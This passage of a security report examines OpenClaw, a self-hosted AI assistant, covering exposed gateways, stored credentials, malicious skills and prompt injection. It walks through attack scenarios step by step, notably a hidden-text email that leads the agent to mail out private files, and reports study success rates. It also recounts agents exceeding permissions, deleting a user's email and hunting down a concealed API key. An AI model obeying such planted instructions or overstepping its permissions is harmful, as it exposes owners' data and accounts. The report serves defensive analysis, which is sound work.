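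### The dispute over broad defaults

The argument for broad defaults is that an assistant that asks about everything isn't very useful, and in March owners objected to one that could only chat. Many tasks also run at night or while the owner is busy. If each new command needs approval, the job stops at the first prompt until the owner answers, or fails when the prompt expires.

Prompts also become less useful with repetition, because a person who has approved fifty harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one carefully. OpenClaw calls ask mode "noisy for busy agents". Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code, its programming agent, which asked by default before every file change and shell command. *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default, but says it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away, and that some developers turned the checks off altogether.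 Those developers lost whatever protection the prompts gave them. Both companies want their agents to run with fewer interruptions, so their accounts are not neutral.

Steinberger defended the design on the OpenClaw blog in the spring. He wrote that the program is for one trusted person per agent, that nothing that can run tools and hold credentials is safe by default, and that many critics report normal operation as a flaw. Between January 10 and April 30, the project received 1,309 security reports, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including some whose reasoning was "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution). He also objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents. He said the researchers had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as typical.

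That objection is only partly convincing. Two of the conditions Steinberger complained about, broad shell access and no sandbox, were the project's own defaults by the time he wrote. His stronger point is that the researchers let hostile people talk to the agents, which the design doesn't support.

Critics reply that many people get the default permissions without deliberately choosing them. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems more interesting and more dangerous. According to the article, most average users are unlikely to fully understand the security problems. The number of owners who keep the default permissions is unknown because internet scans do not show permission settings, but many owners kept other defaults, such as the standard port, which suggests that the number is large.

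Palo Alto Networks' early 2026 analysis, *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, pointed out that third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges. An owner who installs a skill to check the weather therefore also gives its instructions access to the shell and every connected account. Version 2.0 shows the owner what access an external plugin (a package that can add tools and other functions) requests, and asks again if an update requests more. Plugins already in use keep their access without this review.

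Owners can also choose something between approving every action and approving none. In August 2026 Anthropic made approval by an AI reviewer the default for most Claude Code subscribers. A separate classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. OpenClaw has a comparable mode and recommends it for businesses, but leaves it off by default. An AI reviewer can be wrong, and it would not have known what Yue had asked for, but it would stop some obvious disasters while taking little of the owner's attention.

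The argument about prompts doesn't justify leaving the sandbox off either, because commands can run in a sandbox without prompts while the sandbox limits the damage they can do. The reason to leave it off is that it makes setup longer. The owner has to install a container program and decide which folders the assistant can see before the assistant can work with the files it was installed to handle. The developers were trying to shorten setup in 2026, and OpenClaw traces version 2.0 to that effort.

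## What an intruder gains, and what attacks have been observed

An intruder with owner access to the gateway can give the assistant commands or copy the credentials it uses. Shutting the intruder out stops the commands, but copied credentials usually keep working from any computer until the owner cancels each one with the service that issued it.

### What lies within reach

Most of what an intruder would want is in one directory, ~/.openclaw. The locations below are from OpenClaw's *Secrets and storage*, updated with the changes in version 2.0.

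| What | Where the gateway keeps it | Form on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack | The settings file, environment variables (values a program receives when it starts) or, for Telegram, a separate file | Plain text, unless the owner has moved them to a secret store |
| The WhatsApp session | A credentials file for each linked account | Text file |
| Keys and logins for model providers | A database for each agent | SQLite |
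| Logins to services connected through MCP, a standard for linking tools to models | The gateway's main database | SQLite |
| Transcripts | Databases since version 2.0, files before | SQLite |
| Memory notes and the file describing the assistant's character | The assistant's workspace | Plain text |

OpenClaw 2.0 moved sessions and transcripts into SQLite, but this did not hide them from an intruder. SQLite keeps a whole database in one file and does not encrypt it by itself, so a program allowed to open the file can normally read it. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* describes the change mainly as a complication for owners who want to downgrade.

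These credentials give an intruder different kinds of access. With a model provider's key, the intruder can run models at the owner's expense. A Telegram bot token gives control of only the bot, not the owner's other Telegram chats, whereas a WhatsApp session lets the intruder act as whichever account the owner linked. Email and calendar tokens expose the owner's correspondence and appointments. Cruz also lists company code repositories and smart home devices among the things an intruder could reach.

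Transcripts may be the hardest loss to assess, because owners rarely remember what is in them. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) uses dummy values to reconstruct one way that secrets end up there. An owner asks the assistant to find a fault in a software project, the assistant opens the project's configuration files, and the keys in them pass into the model's context or its reply. On a shared gateway, an intruder may also reach other people's transcripts through broad default access. OpenClaw's *Release notes* include an instruction for owners to review that access before upgrading.

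The table omits browser logins because they stay in the browser. If the owner has let the assistant control a signed-in Chrome window, an intruder can make the assistant open webmail in it without seeing a password. For this reason, OpenClaw advises owners to treat remote browser control like operator access. The shell tool also gives an intruder access to the user account's other files, such as login keys for other servers.

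OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends encrypting the whole disk. This protects the data if someone steals the computer, but not if an intruder gets in through a running gateway, because the disk is unlocked while the machine is in use.

### What the secret store of version 2.0 changes

Before version 2.0, an owner could already replace a credential in the settings file with a SecretRef, a pointer to a value kept elsewhere. The feature was optional for each credential, and OpenClaw warned that any plain-text copy left in a file the assistant could open remained readable. Version 2.0 gave the gateway its own store, with two kinds of entry.

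The control panel cannot display a protected credential after the owner saves it. When the gateway uses a protected key to call a model provider, most of the program handles only an encrypted placeholder, and the gateway substitutes the real value shortly before sending the request. The assistant can ask for a new credential through a masked prompt, so the owner no longer has to paste it into the chat, where it would enter the transcript.

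Shell commands get similar protection only if the owner turns on a separate proxy, which is off by default. The command then receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key only for servers the owner has named for that key. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, a placeholder sent anywhere else is refused or remains useless.

The other kind of entry holds values that the assistant is meant to see. The gateway passes them to commands in plain text, and the assistant can print or send them.

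In January, Jamieson O'Reilly found Anthropic keys, Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials and links for attaching a device to a Signal account, all in plain text in a settings file that the control panel displayed, according to PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*. Protecting these entries would have prevented part of what O'Reilly did, because the page would have shown pointers instead of the secrets themselves.

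The store gives much less protection against an intruder who can run commands. It is a SQLite file that is not encrypted on disk, as ClawBeat also noted. Only the gateway's user account may open it, but commands run outside a sandbox use that same account. OpenClaw's *Secrets* states that a SecretRef "does not stop a host-exec agent from reading files" and that this protection has to come from the sandbox, which is off by default. Old copies of keys can also remain outside the store. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* counts a migration as complete only when the owner has removed them from the settings file, the model-login database and several other places.

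In an experiment that predates the store, Cruz asked the assistant on Bitsight's own installation for its configuration file. It produced one that mentioned Anthropic but did not contain the key. When Cruz asked for the key itself, the assistant searched configuration files, environment variables and other likely places until it found it.

An intruder can use a hidden key through the assistant. To send an email as the owner, for example, the intruder can ask the assistant, which has permission to send email.

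### From one token to two accounts

Suppose an owner has connected the assistant to a mailbox and to a private code repository on GitHub, and a stranger obtains the gateway token. The losses could then go as follows:

1. The stranger presents the token. Device pairing may block the control panel, but the gateway's HTTP endpoints give full powers to anyone with the token.
2. The stranger asks the assistant, in ordinary language, to summarize recent mail. The assistant uses the mail credential it already has, so the stranger needs no password.
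3. The stranger looks through the settings and stored files and copies the tokens for both services. Auth0, a company that sells login services, described OpenClaw as keeping its tokens for Gmail, GitHub, Slack and Google Calendar in a single file. The current version uses several files, but the same user account can read them all.
4. The GitHub token opens the private code. If it permits writing, the stranger can also change the code, which affects everyone who uses the program.
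5. The mailbox receives password-reset links for the owner's other accounts. Those without a second login step may fall too.
6. The owner notices and replaces the gateway token. This closes the gateway, but both copied tokens still work until the owner revokes them at Google and at GitHub.

In this example, the stranger gained both accounts because one program held working credentials for each. Neither service had a flaw. The damage at step 4 depends on the access the owner granted. One Reddit user in the study by Akhond and colleagues recommends giving the assistant a GitHub token that can only propose changes, which would leave a person to approve them.

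### Why abuse looks like ordinary activity

When an intruder tells the assistant to send an email, the email leaves from the owner's server with the owner's credential, just as it would if the owner had asked. The mail service therefore has no unfamiliar device or location to flag. Activity at three in the morning is also weak evidence of an intrusion, since owners install these assistants partly to work overnight. In Cruz's experiment, the search for the key used commands that an assistant might also run to fix a broken login.

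Other warning signs are ambiguous too. A sudden rise in model costs can mean that someone has stolen the key, but one user quoted by Akhond and colleagues lost about two million tokens in six hours because the assistant kept retrying a task while the user slept. Another user reported that OpenClaw had begun sending Discord and Instagram messages without permission. The cause could be a model error, instructions hidden in something the model read, or an intruder, and the messages would look the same in each case.

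A thief who uses a copied token from another computer is easier to tell apart from the owner, because the service may detect a new address. The assistant's logs can also help. According to OpenClaw, version 2.0 added logs of message delivery, tool decisions and the identity behind each run. But a gateway token does not identify a person, so someone using it can appear in those logs as the owner. An intruder with shell access may also be able to delete logs kept on the same machine.

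### What arrived at a decoy gateway

O'Reilly gained access to real people's assistants for research, and a copy of MITRE's record classifies the case as an exercise. The record lists downloading private conversations and impersonating owners only as things an intruder could do.

Researchers set up a honeypot, or decoy, on the gateway's default port, and Cruz quotes their account of what happened. The first probes arrived within minutes, and some contained text meant to manipulate the model. The more skilled attackers ignored the model and connected directly to the gateway's WebSocket interface, where they tried to bypass the login, run commands, and make the gateway use an older version of its protocol from before the security fixes. Every function they tried existed in OpenClaw's code, so the team concluded that they had read the source code.

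Attempts like these go beyond the counting that internet scanners do, so at least some people were trying to break in. The quoted account doesn't include how many visitors there were, over what period, or who they were, and some may have been security researchers sending test attacks. It therefore can't establish how often a real gateway came under attack. It does suggest that training the model to resist manipulation would not have been enough, because the skilled visitors never interacted with the model.

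### The 549 instances linked to earlier breaches

In February, SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 exposed instances it had found, or 1.4%, to "prior breach activity". Infosecurity Magazine took this as evidence that attackers were already getting into systems through exposed assistants. SiliconANGLE concluded only that some of the affected environments had already been compromised.

A match between an exposed panel's address and a breach record can mean that someone broke into that machine, but it can also come from the history of the hosting company or an earlier customer. Hosting companies run most of the servers with exposed panels, and they routinely reassign a deleted server's address to another customer. OpenClaw's first release with a control panel came out in early January 2026, so a breach recorded before then cannot have come through an OpenClaw panel.

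SecurityScorecard's later figure of 53,300 is almost a hundred times its earlier one, although the company's count of exposed addresses grew by only about half. The company must have changed either what it counted as a link or the data it used. HEAL Security repeated the later figure as a sign that many assistants run in compromised environments, but neither figure is a count of hacked gateways.

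A scan from outside can't link a breach to a gateway, because that requires evidence from the machine, such as an unknown paired device followed by commands the owner did not request.

### Malware that collects credentials

An owner can lose the same credentials without exposing the gateway. Information-stealing malware typically copies files from known locations and sends them to its operators, who can easily add OpenClaw's standard directory to the list. Configuring the gateway to listen only on 127.0.0.1 doesn't prevent this, because the malware is already running on the machine. That setting does limit what an outsider can do with a stolen gateway token, but stolen Slack or GitHub tokens work from anywhere.

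Malicious skills have been one way onto the machine. The ClawHavoc campaign used them to target the credentials that OpenClaw stores in plain text. Auth0, which sells an alternative, cites the campaign to argue that encrypting the credentials file or using a secrets manager is not enough, because every skill shares the assistant's access. That argument is consistent with OpenClaw's own warnings about commands that run on the host. Infosecurity Magazine has also reported on hundreds of malicious add-ons for cryptocurrency trading, and a Reddit user in Akhond and colleagues' data described an add-on installed by developers that was "quietly grabbing AWS creds, .env, SSH keys".

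Fake copies of the program are a related danger. Cruz cites a finding by the security company Malwarebytes that look-alike web addresses and a cloned code repository appeared within days of the project's first name change. Some of the sites allegedly offered compromised versions. By setting one up, an owner would have given an attacker everything described above.

### Confirmed break-ins

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) documents a large criminal operation that an attacker ran with help from OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code. The victims were websites, not assistants, and they were vulnerable because of React2Shell, a flaw in the React web software that has nothing to do with OpenClaw. The attacker scanned millions of targets, broke into more than 900, collected secrets automatically, and then checked which stolen data was valid and which victims deserved more attention.

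The case shows what criminals do with harvested keys. Investigators could confirm and count successful attacks because the attacker had left a server and its logs exposed.

For gateways, by contrast, neither the decoy nor SecurityScorecard's matches identify an owner whose assistant a criminal entered through an exposed panel, and O'Reilly entered as a researcher. There is therefore much less public proof of successful break-ins than of exposure and attempts.

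Break-ins may really have been uncommon. Most panels that Censys saw in January required a token, and the setup wizard usually generated a strong one. Many rented servers were also experiments with little on them. But successful break-ins could easily go unreported, because private owners seldom keep or read logs and have no general duty to announce a breach, and abuse through the assistant resembles its normal work. If a thief copies a key and uses it weeks later, the owner sees a strange charge from a model provider and may never connect it with the gateway.

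### What users reported

Akhond and colleagues, at York University in Canada, studied what users and developers had reported. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums about OpenClaw, written between January and July, and 358 issues with a security label from the project's GitHub repository.

Two language models screened the Reddit posts, and the researchers kept the 1,218 that both flagged. People then read all of these and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern, along with 180 of the GitHub issues. For each report, two annotators assigned labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of software flaw types, and a third person settled disagreements. The two annotators agreed exactly on 96.6% of items across the study's three coding tasks.

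A report could receive several labels. One Reddit post described an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, credentials in plain text and missing logs, and each counted as a separate weakness. The result was 521 weaknesses of 59 types, which the researchers grouped into eight categories:

| Category | Weaknesses | Share | Typical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Open gateway, weak login, assistant exceeding its permissions |
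| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files visible to the wrong people |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text influencing the assistant or its tools |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Malicious skills and unsafe add-ons |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected credentials |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Public interfaces and unsafe bind settings |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Runaway loops and costs |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

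The 35.3% is a share of reported weaknesses, not of users or break-ins. It also isn't the share caused by exposed gateways, because the category includes assistants that went beyond what their owners had allowed, and some exposure problems are counted in the separate Network category. The researchers treat the reports as concerns and did not check whether each flaw was exploitable.

Reddit supplied 63% of the weaknesses from fewer than half of the reports, because its posts averaged two labels each and the GitHub issues about one. Some Reddit posts pass on news instead of personal experience. One repeats a count of more than 900 exposed gateways, so publicity about internet scans probably raised the share of access weaknesses.

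The screening may also have missed relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no mistakes, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of 1%. Across 25,000 posts, that would be about 250 missed reports, more than the 162 they kept. They therefore describe their counts as lower bounds.

Access ranked first in the official advisories as well as in the Reddit data. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, the largest group concerned the gateway's WebSocket interface, where the login checks take place. The Reddit data end in July, before version 2.0 introduced the secret store and the new logs, so they can't show whether either has reduced the problems users report.

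## Private data, untrusted input and outbound channels in one agent

An owner can keep strangers off the gateway by leaving it on loopback, using a long random token and approving only their own devices. But much of the assistant's work is reading email, web pages and documents, including ones written by strangers. The gateway fetches this text itself, so its login checks don't apply to the people who wrote it. If the model follows an instruction hidden in an email, the sender can use the assistant's permissions without connecting to the gateway.

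### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A hidden instruction is most dangerous when the assistant has something worth stealing and a way to send it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model
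- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data

Willison addressed the warning to people who choose their own tools, as OpenClaw owners do when they connect a mailbox, a browser and a chat app. The post lists 14 earlier cases in commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. An owner who combines tools from several sources has no vendor to make such fixes.

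Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule for developers. An agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should approve the agent's actions.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
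| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Action | Communicating externally | Communicating externally or changing state |

The most important difference is in the last row. An agent that can delete files or make a payment but cannot send anything to a stranger lacks one part of the trifecta. It still has the third property in Meta's rule, because deleting a file changes state. Meta also applies the rule to each session separately. An agent may browse the web and then open internal data if it loses the ability to communicate when it switches and cannot switch back.

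Meta's rule does not cover every harm either. An agent with no private data can still read a stranger's instructions and send spam, which Meta lists among the threats the rule leaves open. Human approval can also fail if the person confirms a warning without reading it.

### An email that sends data out

Suppose an owner has connected a mailbox to the assistant and keeps a shopping list in a file. The assistant's checklist includes a quick look at new mail.

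1. A stranger sends a gardening newsletter to the owner's ordinary email address. One line, in white letters on a white background, asks whoever processes the newsletter to email the owner's shopping list to the sender.
2. At 3 a.m. the gateway starts a heartbeat, and the model works through the checklist and calls the mail tool.
3. The tool returns the newsletter as plain text. Plain text has no colors, so the hidden line looks like any other.
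4. The model treats the line as part of its task and calls the file tool to read the shopping list.
5. The gateway checks that the request has the right form, which it does, and opens the file.
6. The model calls the mail tool again to send the list. Unless the owner has restricted sending, the email leaves from the owner's own account.
7. The model finds nothing urgent and ends with the fixed phrase that the gateway discards. The owner receives no message.

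The model may well ignore the line at step 4, and then the owner loses nothing. But if it follows the line, no later step checks whether the owner or the stranger prompted the email. The gateway token and device pairing don't prevent this, because the stranger never connected to the gateway. In Willison's own example, which has higher stakes, an email asks the assistant to forward password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox, which would also remove the evidence.

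Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw through which a specially written email could lead Copilot to expose sensitive data even if the user clicked on nothing. The demonstration proved that the attack was possible, but it is not evidence that anyone stole data this way. Microsoft patched the flaw.

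Willison describes another case, in GitHub's official MCP server, which lets models use the site. That one tool had all three capabilities, since it could read public bug reports (which anyone can file), access private code repositories, and create a code proposal that exposed what it found there.

### What removing one capability prevents

An OpenClaw installation with default permissions has all three capabilities from the start, because a shell command can read the owner's files, download a web page and send data to another server. Connecting accounts adds more of each. A mailbox, for example, holds private data, receives text from strangers and lets the agent send messages.

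| Capability removed | Attacks that fail | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Theft of mail, files and credentials | Spam, attacks on other computers, damage to the machine |
| Untrusted content | Instructions hidden in text that strangers wrote | The model's own mistakes, and intruders who have the gateway token |
| External communication | Sending data to the attacker | Deleted or altered files, false answers, instructions left in memory |

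Meta works through the same choices for an imaginary email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A personal assistant needs real data to be useful, so in practice its owner has to restrict what it reads or what it sends. Neither restriction is complete, because a trusted sender can forward a stranger's text and an attacker can take over a trusted account.

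External communication is also hard to remove, because an assistant without the message tool can still send data out through a shell or by fetching web pages. Willison points out that any web request can carry stolen data, for example in the URL. A link in the assistant's reply can also leak data if the owner clicks it.

An agent can take destructive actions without an outbound channel. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested KimiClaw, a hosted assistant that the Chinese company Moonshot AI built on OpenClaw. None of the 15 attempts to make it send data out succeeded, but five of 15 attempts to make it damage data or disrupt the system did. Summer Yue's assistant deleted her email without any attacker involved, and an attacker could try to cause the same result with a hidden instruction.

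An attacker can also try to make an assistant give a false answer. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a workshop announcement in which a hidden instruction changes the starting time from 10 to 11 a.m. and leaves the rest correct. An owner whose assistant reports the wrong time has little reason to suspect an attack. The study compared such attacks with ordinary ones, which typically try to make a model abandon its task, and allowed three attempts per case. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, followed the ordinary instructions in 3.2% of language tasks and the ones that introduced errors in 36.7%. All seven models tested were more vulnerable to the subtle attacks.

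### Who may message the assistant

An attacker doesn't need to hide anything if the assistant accepts their messages directly. OpenClaw has three policies for private messages from people other than the owner:

- **Pairing**, the default on most channels. An unknown sender receives a code, and the assistant does not act on their messages until the owner approves it. This is separate from device pairing.
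- **Allowlist.** The assistant accepts messages only from senders on the owner's list.
- **Open.** Anyone who finds the account can give the assistant instructions. The owner has to choose this mode explicitly.

In a group chat, the owner can have the assistant respond only to listed members and only when someone mentions it. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, reviewed these controls in OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. The IBM Research team considered access control the program's main defense but found the rules hard to understand. Rules can apply to the whole gateway, one agent, one session or one tool, and the precedence between these levels is complicated. An owner can write a valid rule that does not do what they intended, and an automated audit may miss the mistake because it has no information about the owner's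 intent.

Even a correct policy checks only who sent a message, not who wrote the text in it. If the owner's brother is on the allowlist and forwards an article, the model reads text written by the article's author. Email that the assistant reads with a tool bypasses these policies completely, because the owner or a schedule triggers the request to read it, but anyone who knows the address can send it.

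### Web pages, groups, skills and forums for agents

Web pages can carry malicious instructions much as email can, except that the attacker has to wait for the assistant to visit. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a page whose hidden text contains a request to upload a local configuration file so that the page's information can be verified. The request sounds like a step in the task, which makes it harder for the model to recognize as an attack. Eykholt and colleagues list photos from a paired phone as another possible carrier, since a model can read words in an image.

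Files can carry instructions too. Wang, Gao and colleagues describe an attack on KimiClaw through a request to review code. Instructions in the code file's comments diverted the assistant from the review. Reviewers expect to find ordinary language in comments because programmers use them to explain their code to other people.

Group chats bring in text from people the owner may not have approved. A list of allowed members controls who can give the assistant a task, but if the gateway also supplies earlier messages for context, those may come from members who are not on the list.

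Skills are different because the owner installs them on purpose, so it is reasonable for the model to follow their instructions. An attacker who publishes a skill therefore has to hide the malicious instruction only from the owner, not from the model. Ying and colleagues report that attackers uploaded poisoned skills to ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and used them to take over people's machines. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes, so this figure doesn't measure how many skills are malicious.

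Moltbook is a forum where AI agents, many of them OpenClaw assistants, post and reply to one another. A participating assistant reads text by authors its owner doesn't know, and one post can reach many assistants. If an owner adds the forum to the heartbeat checklist and the assistant reads ten posts each time, it reads 480 posts a day at the default interval of 30 minutes. Qi and colleagues chose OpenClaw and Moltbook together as their case study of security failures in open-source agents.

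### What running all day adds

A person who asks a chatbot to summarize a page sees the answer and may notice something odd, but when an assistant reads mail at night, no one is watching it or answering approval prompts. Meta acknowledges that background processes are difficult to reconcile with the Rule of Two.

An assistant that runs constantly also gives attackers many more attempts. A stranger can send it a new email every day at almost no cost, and it will read each one.

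Persistent memory lets a successful prompt injection remain in effect after the original email is deleted. If a hidden instruction gets the model to write a new rule into a file that the gateway adds to the context of later runs, the model will read that rule in unrelated conversations, where it looks like something the owner wanted.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study of automated attacks on OpenClaw and similar agents, tested this with AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions. With every model tested, OpenClaw carried out the attacker's action in more than half of the 30 test cases. Thirty cases are too few for a precise rate, but the result suggests that models are poor at rejecting malicious instructions in their own files.

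### The chance that one of many attempts succeeds

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all of n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

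| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. If every attack that gets past such a filter works, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

The formula overstates the risk from repeated copies of one email because real attempts are not fully independent. If 1% of possible messages always fool a model and the other 99% never do, an attacker who sends 100 different messages has a 63% chance of success, but one who sends the same message 100 times has only a 1% chance.

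*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested whether repeated attempts succeed independently of one another, using open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Its measure of departure from independence was 1.24, where 1 means none. The estimated chance of success after ten attempts was 99.6%, or 93.6% if the attacker only resent one prompt. The formula based on independence held up fairly well, but single attempts against these models succeeded about half the time. If only 1% of attempts succeeded, those successes could depend much more on the wording of particular messages.

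The formula understates the risk if the attacker learns from failures, because p then rises with each attempt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measures this directly by having eight teams of two AI agents improve an attack together, with up to 20 test calls per agent. Its main result is the share of scenarios in which the defending model resists a given number of these attempts.

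A stranger who emails someone's assistant usually can't see how it responds, which makes it harder to improve the attack. But OpenClaw is free, so an attacker can install a copy and practice on it first. Eykholt and colleagues found the same problem with a proprietary assistant that was open to the public. Its detailed replies to failed attacks would have let an attacker refine the wording in a private project before using it on a valuable one. An email rehearsed this way may succeed on the first real attempt.

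### The April 2026 evaluation

Wang, Gao and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five commercial products built on it in April 2026. They ran the same 205 test cases on each, in 13 categories that follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information to destroying data. The counts below come from adding up the results by category:

| Assistant | Supplier | Successful attacks | Share of 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
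| QClaw | Tencent | 113 | 55.1% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | 102 | 49.8% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | 84 | 41.0% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 61 | 29.8% |
| OpenClaw | Open-source project | 40 | 19.5% |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 33 | 16.1% |

The paper's overall percentages are slightly lower, with 54.85% for QClaw, apparently because the calculation used 206 cases.

Most of the cases give the assistant a dangerous instruction directly, as someone could if the owner had chosen the open policy, so the results don't measure how often hidden instructions succeed. Many of the instructions are also requests an owner might reasonably make, such as listing network connections. Of OpenClaw's 40 failures, 26 were in the two information-gathering categories. QClaw's results are more worrying, because it complied in 12 of 14 attempts to obtain credentials and 12 of 15 attempts to send data out.

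The model and the program around it both affected the results. OpenClaw failed 40 cases with GPT-5.4 mini and 50 with Kimi K2.5. KimiClaw, which also uses Kimi K2.5, failed 84. A model's failure rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant using it will perform. Suppliers have also released newer models since April.

### The IBM penetration tests

In May 2026, Eykholt and colleagues published the penetration tests they had carried out in 2025 on two proprietary products, not on OpenClaw. Penetration tests look for any way in, so they show which attacks are possible but don't measure how often attacks succeed.

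One product was an assistant that fixed bugs reported in GitHub projects. Anyone could write a bug report, and the assistant worked on it after a project owner tagged it. The testers hid instructions in a report using formatting that the page did not display, so the owner saw a normal report while the model received the instructions. The assistant could run only approved commands, but some of those could start other programs, and the testers eventually ran their own commands on the company's servers.

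The test is a good argument against the product developers' claim that a user who tags a report consents to whatever the assistant does, because people can't consent to instructions they can't see. Any approval based on a message as the owner sees it has the same weakness. A prompt that shows the exact command about to run is more useful.

The other product let customers build their own agents, and the testers acted as a malicious customer. The model recognized that the code they asked for might be unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway.

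### Results on newer models

Studies from October and November 2026 are closer to what an owner faces because their attacks use hidden or deceptive content. *INFUSE* (2026) and *AutoRedClaw* placed instructions in material that agents encountered while working. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested the company's own model and ten other open-weight models against one fixed message, written as if from the user, that asked the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. In *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), GPT-5.4 played a social engineer and tried to deceive personal assistants.

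| Study | What the researchers tested | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE* | 19 models | 19.6% on average, with 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Two coding agents, 30 cases each | 23.3% for Codex, 16.7% for Claude Code |
| Reflection AI | 11 open-weight models | 0% to 45.4% |
| *Multimodal-SEA* | Three models as personal assistants | 11.7% for Claude Opus 5, 14.3% for Kimi K3, 34.8% for GLM 5.3 Flash |

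The type of attack mattered at least as much as the model. Kimi K3 followed the fixed message in 0.0% and 0.2% of episodes in Reflection AI's two tests, but the social engineer succeeded against it 14.3% of the time. The settings differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model that resists a well-known attack may still fail against a more patient one. Reflection AI also warns that its results do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

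DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed none of the 949 planted instructions in the larger of Reflection AI's tests, but by a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have roughly a one in four chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Both figures assume that real emails resemble the test messages.

Some of the other differences are less meaningful than they look. Codex and Claude Code differ by two cases out of 30. Claude Haiku 4.5's apparent resistance in *INFUSE* came partly from leaving users' tasks unfinished, as its completion rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

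Reflection AI also tested a short instruction telling the model to treat tool results as data. It cut the attack success rate for Inkling 1T, the most vulnerable model, from 43.4% to 1.1% in the larger test, but left GPT-OSS-120B at 11.6% in the smaller one. Again, these results apply only to the fixed message.

No study has measured how likely an ordinary email is to take over an ordinary owner's assistant, and that risk also depends on how many attackers try. The best current models resist simple hidden instructions almost every time. More elaborate attacks still succeeded more than 10% of the time against models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which is far too often for an assistant that reads strangers' mail unsupervised.

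### Whether injection alone is a vulnerability

OpenClaw's developers reject reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a login, a policy or the sandbox. This rule has a practical advantage. No update to OpenClaw can make a model immune to prompt injection, so if the project issued an advisory for each new wording that fooled some model, owners would have trouble finding the advisories they could act on. Willison also thinks that users have to protect themselves by not combining private data, untrusted input and outbound channels in one agent.

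Under this rule, fewer attacks count as vulnerabilities when the settings are looser. If the owner has required approval for shell commands and a hidden instruction in an email gets one to run without it, the attack has bypassed a policy and the developers would accept the report. The default settings don't require approval, so the same email can trigger the same command without bypassing a policy, and the report is invalid.

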